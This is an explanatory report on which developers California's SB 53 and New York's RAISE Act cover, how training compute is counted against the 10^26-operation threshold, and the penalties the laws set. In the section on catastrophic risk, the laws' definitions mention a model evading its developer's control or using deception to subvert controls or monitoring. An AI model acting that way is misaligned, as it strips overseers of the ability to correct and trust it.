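# Which AI developers beyond the leading laboratories are covered by California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

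## The two laws and the classes of developer they create

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are state laws on the safety of AI models trained with the most computing power. Both require developers of these models to publish information about them and report serious incidents to the state. Developers with the highest revenues must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Neither law sets a level of safety that models must reach. The laws don't name the companies they cover, so each developer has to work out from the definitions whether the law applies to it.

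Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, a year earlier and then convened a working group on frontier models, whose recommendations SB 53 was meant to carry out. In the findings that open the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature gives the aim as alerting policymakers and the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that more legislation may be needed then.

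New York took two steps. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, having agreed changes with the legislature, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out. Its sponsors, in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), presented it as protection against severe risks such as AI help in making bioweapons. The version that passed in June 2025 had applied to "large developers", those spending $100 million or more on computing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The amendment repealed that text and put California's definitions in its place almost word for word, as the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) shows. Most of the analysis of who falls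 under one law therefore carries over to the other. (Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law as well, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.)

### Five questions, in order

Coverage comes down to five questions. The order matters, because a company's revenue is irrelevant until the first three answers are yes.

1. Is the model a foundation model? It has to meet three conditions at once: "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". The language model behind a general chatbot plainly meets them. A model built only to forecast the weather would probably fail the second and third, however much computing went into it.

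2. Did its training pass 10^26 operations? A frontier model is a foundation model trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run.

3. Who trained it? A frontier developer is "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and who has used or intends to use that much computing power on it. A company can therefore become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run, before any finished model exists. Neither statute gives the status an end date, so a company that crossed the line once appears to remain a frontier developer even if its later models are small.

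4. What did the group earn last year? A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that "together with its affiliates" had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controller with it. This answer can change every January.

5. Does the law reach it? New York's act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". It exempts the academic AI research of accredited New York colleges and universities, and the Empire AI research consortium. SB 53 has no matching territorial clause and no academic exemption, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that it may apply outside California.

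The third question excludes far more companies than the fourth. Businesses that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* points out. Running a data center does not make a company a frontier developer either, because the definition depends on training a model. Some early commentary on SB 53 read the law too broadly. CIO Dive quoted Jason Schloetzer, a Georgetown business professor, who thought that enterprises operating large data centers might have direct obligations such as hiring third-party auditors, but legislators had dropped a planned audit requirement before they passed the bill.

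If the answer to the fourth question is "no", the developer is still a frontier developer but has fewer duties. The statutes have no name for such a developer, so this report uses "smaller frontier developer".

### What each class owes

Both laws impose a short list of duties on every frontier developer and a longer, additional list on large frontier developers. New York's incident reports and registrations go to DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services.

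| Duty | Who owes it | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | Every frontier developer | On its website, before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model | Same |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
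| Warning of imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same |
| No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes |
| No gagging of, or retaliation against, safety staff who report dangers or violations; notice to them of their rights | Every frontier developer | Yes | No such rule |
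| Frontier AI framework | Large only | Publish it, comply with it, review it yearly, publish material changes within 30 days | Same, but the framework must describe the developer's practices "in detail" |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments in the transparency report | Large only | Yes | Yes |
| Summaries of risk assessments for internal use of models | Large only | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that DIGIT accepts |
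| Anonymous internal reporting channel for safety staff | Large only | Yes, with monthly updates to the person reporting | No such rule |
| Registration and a share of DIGIT's costs | Large only | No such rule | Yes, with renewal at least every two years |

The basic transparency report need only give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer can put all of that in the model card it may well publish anyway. The lawyer Lily Li told CIO Dive that the smaller developer's transparency obligation was "much more circumscribed". The statute requires summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments only from large developers, although the Future of Privacy Forum lists the assessments among the contents of every frontier developer's report.

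A developer must produce a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A smaller frontier developer that keeps its model in-house therefore doesn't have to produce a transparency report. It must still report incidents, including those in its own use of the model.

The statutes define incidents narrowly. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Harm from such a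 risk is a critical safety incident. So is death or injury that follows from a loss of control of the model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts). The remaining kind, which requires no injury, occurs when a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This is probably the most likely reason a smaller developer would ever file a report, and if both laws cover the model, the developer will have to meet New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours.

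### The penalty clauses

SB 53 imposes some duties on all frontier developers, but its civil penalties apply only to large ones. Section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code penalizes a "large frontier developer" that fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, report an incident, or comply with its own framework, or that makes a false or misleading statement. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it.

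New York's clause, *Section 1427 Violations* (New York State Senate, 2026), has the same list and the same limit. The attorney general may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one "where a large frontier developer fails" in one of these ways.

Several of the listed failures breach duties that apply to every frontier developer. A smaller developer can break either law by omitting its transparency report, misleading the public about catastrophic risk or failing to report an incident, yet the wording of neither penalty clause covers it. The difference seems deliberate, because the drafters wrote "frontier developer" in the sections that impose those duties and "large frontier developer" in the sections that punish breaches. It also fits California's stated aim of sparing smaller companies.

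Law firms mostly read the clauses this way. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) and ZwillGen both describe California's penalty as one for large frontier developers, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes New York's the same way. Davis Wright Tremaine lists the New York penalties among the provisions that apply to all frontier developers, but Section 1427 does not support that reading.

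In New York, DIGIT can also impose a second penalty itself, after a hearing, of $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to register or to correct false information in its registration. Only large frontier developers have to register, so DIGIT can make little or no use of this penalty against smaller ones, though the clause is worded loosely enough that someone might try to apply it more widely. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* begins the clause with "any person" and refers in it to a "large frontier model", a term that the act never defines.

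### What remains against a smaller frontier developer

In California, the main risk to a smaller developer is disclosure by its own staff. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 added, applies to every frontier developer. It protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may disclose information to the attorney general, to a federal authority, or to a superior or colleague with power to act on it. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53.

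That second ground matters for smaller developers. The penalty clause sets no penalty for them if they omit a transparency report, but they could be sued for firing the safety engineer who reported the omission. An employee who sues must show that protected activity more likely than not contributed to the firing. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have fired the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can order temporary relief while the case proceeds, and an appeal does not suspend that order. An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees.

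Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes this as a private right of action. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) adds that relief is limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees. That may be right for section 1107.1 alone, which mentions no damages. But the section's remedies add to those available under other laws, and it leaves intact section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, which also protects employees outside the safety team.

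The RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, and section 1427 creates no private right to sue over violations of the act. Employees in New York have to rely on the state's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law. It bars private employers from retaliating against employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it lets those employees sue over retaliation. A smaller developer that fires an engineer for reporting a breach of the RAISE Act could therefore face a suit in New York too.

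It is less clear whether a state attorney general could act against a smaller developer under a more general statute. Both acts provide that they "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". In New York, the attorney general could try section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which allows action against persistent fraud or illegality in business. Another article of the state's General Business Law expressly treats repeated violations as persistent illegality for that purpose. The RAISE Act has no such sentence, and a smaller developer would argue that the omission, together with the wording of section 1427, shows that legislators meant to leave it alone. The attorney general could answer that section 63(12) is a general power and applies without such a sentence. No court can have settled the point, because the act is not yet in force. California's unfair competition law, which covers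 unlawful business practices in general, raises much the same question for SB 53.

New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit for AI enforcement in November 2026. Its remit ranges from data privacy to digital scams and cybersecurity, according to *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (James, 2026).

### The supposed exemption below $500 million

Many accounts present $500 million in revenue as the threshold for being regulated at all. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) said that the RAISE Act "covers companies with over $500 million in annual revenue". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* put the number of companies under SB 53 at five to eight, based on the revenue test, and wrongly stated that no existing model had passed 10^26 operations. Glassman's *California's SB 53* described the act as targeting companies above the revenue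 threshold that train, fine-tune or deploy a frontier model.

Revenue alone does not determine whether a developer is covered. A retailer with $50 billion in sales and no frontier model has no duties under either law. A start-up with $20 million in sales that has trained a frontier model must report incidents and, once it deploys the model, publish a transparency report. In California it must also follow the whistleblower rules. The California committee's analysis states that developers "who only reach the compute threshold" must publish a high-level transparency report, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says the same of all frontier developers. Smaller developers are not subject to the heavier set of duties or the attorney general's penalties under these acts.

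The mistake probably began as an accurate description of a draft. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described amendments that added a $100 million revenue threshold to the definition of "large developer" to avoid overburdening start-ups. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* apparently discussed a version like this, for which "small developer carveout" was a fair description. The September 2025 amendments raised the threshold to $500 million and brought developers below it back under the bill, requiring the shorter transparency report from them.

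## Measuring training compute against the 10^26 line

For a developer that trains its own models, the number of training operations usually determines whether the laws apply. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act prescribes a way to count them, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) notes that the industry has no standard method. The paper, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre about the EU AI Act's similar threshold of 10^25 operations, describes two methods. A developer that trains its own model from scratch can use both because it has the records each requires.

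### Counting from the model and counting from the chips

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token it performs about one multiplication and one addition for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The total comes to six:

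training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The formula counts only active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use a small share of their parameters for each token. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, about an eighth of the 10^26 line. To reach the line, the developer would need about 167 trillion tokens for the same model, or about 830 billion active parameters with the same number of tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train.

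The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, has a theoretical peak speed close to 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Real runs fall well short of the peak because chips wait for data and for each other. Erben and colleagues put typical speeds at 20% to 60% of the peak. At 40%, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 in about 29 days. The same run would take 58 days at 20% and 19 days at 60%.

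The hardware formula can also quickly rule out a developer. Large training runs usually last two to four months, and Erben and colleagues consider it unlikely that any will exceed a year. At 40% utilization, a developer needs about 24,000 H100s to reach the line in four months, or about 8,000 to reach it in a year. Meta used 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 similar chips, which would have needed almost four years to perform 10^26 operations. A start-up that has never had more than a couple of thousand such chips therefore doesn't need a more detailed calculation.

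The two methods rarely give the same answer. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that they differed by an average factor of 1.4. A difference of that size can matter near the line. For example, a developer might get 8 × 10^25 from the model's size and 1.12 × 10^26 from its chip records. For the EU, the same study recommends averaging the two estimates, with a geometric mean in its main text and a harmonic mean in its annex. Either average would put this developer just below 10^26. Neither state's statute has an averaging rule, so this developer would be safer assuming that it had crossed the line.

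### What the statutes add to the original run

Both laws count compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" toward the 10^26 line, according to AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE amendment. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

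The words "preceding foundation model" make the count cumulative. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on a base model and 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, then releases the result as version 1. It later trains version 1 with another 2 × 10^25 operations and releases the result as version 2. No single stage reached 10^26, but the total is now 1.05 × 10^26, so version 2 is a frontier model, although version 1 was not. If the developer had trained version 2 from scratch, the count would have restarted at zero.

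Compute is harder to count when versions branch. If the developer makes two separate variants of the 7 × 10^25 base model, using another 2 × 10^25 operations for each, neither variant is a modification of the other. Each variant's total is then 9 × 10^25, and the wording gives no obvious reason to add the totals together. Developers sometimes merge such variants by averaging their parameters. Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once and add the work on each variant, for a merged total of 1.1 × 10^26.

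Training after the original run used to add too little compute to matter. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much compute as the original run. For DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, they cite an estimate that later training took about 20% of the total compute. At that share, a developer that uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations on the original run would use about 1.06 × 10^26 in total, and a compliance team that tracks only the original run would miss that the model had crossed the line.

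### What the text leaves open

The statutes list kinds of training but don't define where each begins and ends. This hardly matters for a developer at 10^25 operations, but from perhaps 5 × 10^25 upwards it can determine whether the developer's total exceeds 10^26.

The largest gap concerns text that a model generates during reinforcement learning. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. If the developer trains on every token generated, generation makes up a quarter of the total compute. If it trains on only one token in ten, generation makes up more than three quarters. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself, is an extreme case. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and about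 10^11 to learn from it.

Erben and colleagues would count the computing used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning, because the attempts depend on the model's current state and would be much less useful for training a different model. The statutes probably count it too, since they include computing for reinforcement learning, which requires attempts to score. A developer could argue that a frontier model is one "trained using" enough computing power and that generating text changes no parameters, but this argument seems weak when the text's only purpose is to train the model.

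The case is less clear-cut for synthetic data, which a model writes in advance and the developer can reuse to train any number of later models. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate it, partly because synthetic text works much like human writing and an auditor can't easily tell which model produced it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would include it. They would also include the training of any "teacher" model whose outputs the developer uses to train a smaller one, a technique known as distillation. They argue that otherwise a developer can make a project look small by moving work into uncounted stages. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the cost of R1, the model from which DeepSeek partly distilled it.

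Under the European Commission's broader July 2025 guidelines, providers count the compute used to generate synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. They also count the original model's compute towards a distilled model's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The American statutes mention neither. Generating data in advance is not part of the original training run and does not modify an existing model, so the statutory wording suggests that it doesn't count, although "shall include" leaves room for items not listed. New York's legislative history also suggests that the original model's compute doesn't count towards a distilled model's total, because legislators dropped distilled models from the definition when they adopted California's,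 according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

A developer that distills a model from its own teacher is already a frontier developer if the teacher took more than 10^26 operations. Whether the teacher's compute counts toward the student's total matters only when each model is below the line and the two together are above it, for instance at 7 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25.

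The same two groups of researchers disagree about abandoned runs. Erben and colleagues would ignore failed experiments, which they liken to general research. Casper and colleagues would count discarded branches to stop developers from hiding work under that label. The statutes tie the total to a particular model, and an experiment that contributed nothing to a model's parameters is hard to describe as part of its training. The answer is less clear when a run goes wrong and the developer restarts it from a saved copy. The lost steps were part of the same run, and chip records will include them, but a count based on the tokens used to train the finished model will not.

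Developers can train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which roughly doubles a chip's speed. The statutes count "integer or floating-point operations" without adjusting for precision, so an 8-bit operation counts in full. With 8-bit training, the 100,000 chips in the earlier example would cross the line in about two weeks. A few experimental designs replace most multiplications with additions, and Erben and colleagues suggest a multiplier of about 0.16 for them instead of 6. They derive that figure from energy use, but the statutes count operations, so it would probably not help a developer in California or New York.

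Both state laws also count compute used for safety training and minor operations, though researchers have proposed exemptions for each. Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out compute used only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Erben and colleagues oppose this because safety training can also make a model more capable. They would instead spare developers from tracking minor operations in detail if those operations together make up less than 20% of the total.

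### When coverage begins and whether it ends

A developer that has "initiated the training" of a model planned at 1.5 × 10^26 operations is covered from the day training begins, because the definition of a frontier developer includes computing power that the developer "intends to use".

A developer's decisions about model size, training data and reserved chips are evidence of how much compute it intends to use. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers would typically know that a model will exceed a compute threshold one to three weeks before the main run begins. Under the state laws, the developer must also have started training. By the same reasoning, the developer of a model trained in stages would come under the laws when it begins the round of fine-tuning that it expects to take the total past the line.

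The definition covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power. A developer that plans to pass 10^26 operations but abandons the run at 6 × 10^25 seems to fall outside the definition, because it has not used that much and no longer intends to. A developer that pauses the run but means to resume it is still covered.

Once the total passes 10^26, the developer stays covered, because it will always be true that it "has used" that much. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*, a law firm's compliance guide, also concludes that a developer stays covered for a model that once qualified, though it cites no provision. The practical burden may be light, since the reporting duties concern frontier models and a later, smaller model needs no transparency report.

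### Estimates from outside

Most developers of large models don't publish the figures that either formula needs, so journalists and researchers usually turn to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes its procedure. Epoch AI records the training compute a developer reports. If the developer doesn't report it, Epoch AI prefers to calculate the number of operations from the model's size and training data, and it uses chip records where those are available.

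Even the chip method usually involves some guesswork. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, OpenAI disclosed only that training took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilization to estimate the total at 8.1 × 10^21 operations.

When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It uses each curve to convert the undisclosed model's score into a compute estimate, then takes the median across tests. To check the method, Epoch AI hid the known figures for several models and estimated them from scores alone. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate was 4.6 times the true figure for DeepSeek-V2 and about two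 thirds of the true figure for Llama 3.1 405B.

Epoch AI attaches one of three grades to each estimate, and each grade stands for a 90% range. The ranges are wide compared with the distance between most large models and the legal line:

| Grade | 90% range | Whole range below 10^26 if the estimate is under | Whole range above 10^26 if the estimate is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
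| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^27 |

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of took about 5 × 10^26 operations, so a "likely" or "speculative" grade alone cannot establish that any known model exceeded the line. Other evidence sometimes narrows the range. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.5 × 10^26, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which still extends to both sides of the line. The database also records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, so its main figure for a model may be lower than the total that counts under the statutes.

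Reinforcement learning weakens all three methods. Epoch AI does not apply the test-score method to reasoning models because they do extra computing when they answer questions, so a high score may reflect that computing instead of the original training. Counting operations requires knowing how many tokens the model generated and learned from during reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues found in 2025 that only DeepSeek, among the companies with reasoning models they considered, had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute use.

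Chip counts don't show how much compute went into training, because developers also use their chips for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates the total capacity available to each developer, often from its electricity supply and spending. These estimates can show that a developer had enough capacity for a run of 10^26 operations, but not that it carried one out. The first release covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, so most developers outside the leading laboratories are missing from it.

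### Staying below the line by using less compute

Neither statute tests what a model can do, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside both laws however capable it is. The simplest way for a developer to remain outside them is therefore to train a good model with fewer than 10^26 operations. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold.

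Developers can get more capability from less training compute by choosing better training data or by using a mixture of experts, which reduces the operations per token. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, summarizes a list by Pistillo and Villalobos of four techniques that could keep a capable model under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and giving a model more computing time when it answers. The last of these adds nothing to training compute. Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that can make repeated attempts, but offers this as an illustration, not an experimental result.

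Some measured gains are large but narrow. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. Erben and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute. They add that small models still seem to lack the flexibility to reason across many subjects.

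General-purpose models provide better evidence. In a list from about mid-2025, Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 operations and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.4 × 10^25, with an upper bound for Claude of about 10^26. If those estimates are roughly right, both models, which were among the leading laboratories' main products at the time, were below the line. Training methods have improved since, so the same compute should produce a stronger model in late 2026, but it is hard to tell how much stronger without published training figures.

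Most developers that stay below the 10^26 line probably do so because they lack the chips or don't need a larger run, rather than to avoid regulation. For a company with less than $500 million in revenue, crossing the line brings only modest duties, so it would be odd to weaken a product to avoid them. A larger company has more to gain from staying below it, but the cost of compliance is probably small compared with the cost of a training run of this size.

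Developers below the 10^26 line may not stay there for long. Erben and colleagues note that developers have tended to spend efficiency gains on larger models instead of cutting their compute. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a developer would go from 2 × 10^25 operations to 10^26 in a year.

### Whether compute still tracks risk

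The case for a compute threshold is mainly practical. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is the most suitable measure now available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. It correlates with capability and risk, outsiders can in principle verify it, and developers can estimate it before training begins, whereas test scores are available only after a model exists. But Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk. They want regulators to use it as a first filter, followed by closer evaluation, and not to decide from compute alone what precautions a developer must take.

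Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, is more critical. She calls the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted" in a passage quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Much of her argument is that techniques applied after the original training run can make a model far more useful or more dangerous while taking little compute.

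Later evidence gives more support to Hooker on this point. The 2025 study by Erben and colleagues, including Heim, found that the correlation between the original run's compute and capability has weakened. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute were better at predicting the next token, but compute is a much poorer guide to performance on any particular task. One of the study's examples is Tülu 405B, which the research institute AllenAI built by further training Llama 3.1 405B. One late stage, which taught the model to prefer better answers, raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. That stage took about 5 × 10^20 operations, almost a hundred thousand times fewer than the original run.

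Erben and colleagues still support a threshold, but only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, not every model above a fixed level of capability. They recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. Ansari also accepts compute as a preliminary screen but considers it insufficient without rules on how developers and others use models after training.

These positions are closer than they look, since hardly anyone in the debate defends compute as a measure of risk on its own. The criticism still applies to the two state laws, because compute is their only filter. Missing a dangerous model below the line is a more serious error than covering a harmless one above it, because the first leaves the developer with no duties at all, while the second only adds some paperwork.

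Adding a second measure could catch some of these cases. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for compute and development cost, with either one triggering regulation, so that a developer could not avoid it by keeping only one of them low. New York's original bill required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState. Requiring both would have covered fewer models than compute alone. When legislators adopted California's definition, they removed the cost test, which extended the law to cheaper runs above the compute line but still left out capable models below it.

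## Models built on another developer's model

Many companies that train AI models start with an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and train it further for their own purposes. Two firms have then each contributed part of the model's training compute, and it is unclear under the definitions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act whether the second firm becomes a frontier developer.

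Two clauses in the laws' definitions are in tension. The definition of a frontier model counts "computing for the original training run" plus computing for any later modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The definition of a frontier developer covers someone who has trained a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the same specification. Both clauses appear in AGORA's copy of SB 53 and in New York's definitions as published by the New York State Senate.

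Suppose a laboratory trains an open-weight model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and a second firm downloads it and trains it further with another 3 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is above the 10^26 threshold, but neither developer used that many on its own.

### The cumulative and person-specific readings

On a cumulative reading, the second firm is a frontier developer because every operation in the model's history counts, whoever performed it. Under the counting rule, the total "shall include" the original run, and "a preceding foundation model" isn't limited to the developer's own. The definition of a frontier developer refers back to that rule by requiring the person to have used as much computing power "as would meet the technical specifications found in subdivision (i)". The argument is that if those specifications include the original run, the second firm's total does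 too.

On a person-specific reading, the second firm is not a frontier developer, because it used only 3 × 10^25 operations itself. The main textual argument for this reading is that the words "the person has used" would otherwise add almost nothing to the definition. A frontier model by definition took more than 10^26 operations, so anyone who has trained one would meet that condition automatically. Unfinished runs may explain why the cumulative reading still needs "intends to use", but they don't explain "has used". People also wouldn't ordinarily say that a firm that downloads a file has used the computing power that produced it.

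A stricter version of the same argument reads "the developer" in the counting rule as one developer throughout, so the model in the example wouldn't be a frontier model. The second firm would still have no duties under either act, because both acts put their duties on frontier developers.

Under the person-specific reading, nobody in the example is a frontier developer, even though the model exceeds the compute threshold. Two companies could each contribute 9 × 10^25 operations to one model and both stay outside the law. Two subsidiaries of one group might try the same thing, since the acts combine affiliates' revenues but have no rule for combining their compute. New York's act partly addresses this by defining "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". Firms that plan a training run together would probably count as one person, but a firm that downloads a published model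 and never deals with its maker would probably not be acting in concert with anyone. SB 53's own definitions do not include "person".

The person-specific reading seems to fit better with the text and with California's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But the cumulative reading is plausible enough that a company with a lot to lose shouldn't ignore it.

Commentators disagree on whether a developer that fine-tunes an open-weight model must count the base model's compute. Justin Curl, a Harvard law student who advises New Mexico's attorney general on technology, writes in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (2025) that SB 53 "seems to say yes". Out of Control, published while the bill was still before the legislature, argued that only the developer's own compute counts, so firms that customize someone else's model have no obligations.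 A reader objected in the comments, quoting the counting rule and asking why the original training run would not be included.

Law firms' summaries tend to support counting compute cumulatively, but they do not settle the question. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the threshold as including the original run and any later modifications "applied to the model", which leaves out the statute's reference to who applies them. The Future of Privacy Forum also describes a cumulative total. Both descriptions are correct for a developer that carried out every stage itself, so they are weak evidence about a case with two firms. Nelson Mullins goes further, advising companies to list every foundation model they have "trained, fine-tuned, or modified" and estimate its cumulative compute. This is a sensible precaution, but the firm's guide defines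 a frontier developer without the statute's words about the computing power the person has used.

### When the base model is already over the line

The choice of reading matters more if the open-weight model itself took 2 × 10^26 operations. Its developer is then a frontier developer on any reading. If the second firm again adds 3 × 10^25, it is still a frontier developer under the cumulative reading but not under the person-specific one.

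The cumulative reading would also cover a firm that added only 10^21 operations, about what one H100 chip can perform in a month at 40% utilization. A hotel chain that fine-tuned the model to answer booking questions would have trained a frontier model. If the chain earned more than $500 million a year, it would have to publish a frontier AI framework and register in New York. Curl gives the similar example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models extensively and might technically qualify if it fine-tuned one for customer service.

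The phrase "or other material modifications" may limit coverage. The word "other" suggests that fine-tuning counts only when it is itself material, so a firm could argue that a light adjustment doesn't create a new model. But neither act defines "material".

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a specific rule for this situation. In the version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described, a fine-tuned version of a covered model became a covered model in its own right only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The hotel chain's fine-tuning would have been far below that threshold. SB 53 has no equivalent rule. Legislators may have chosen to leave fine-tuners alone, or they may have thought the general counting rule was enough.

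A firm may also be unable to calculate the cumulative compute. Alibaba did not disclose the compute used to train Qwen, as Curl points out, so neither a company that builds on Qwen nor a regulator can be sure of the total. The person-specific reading avoids this problem because a firm has records of its own training.

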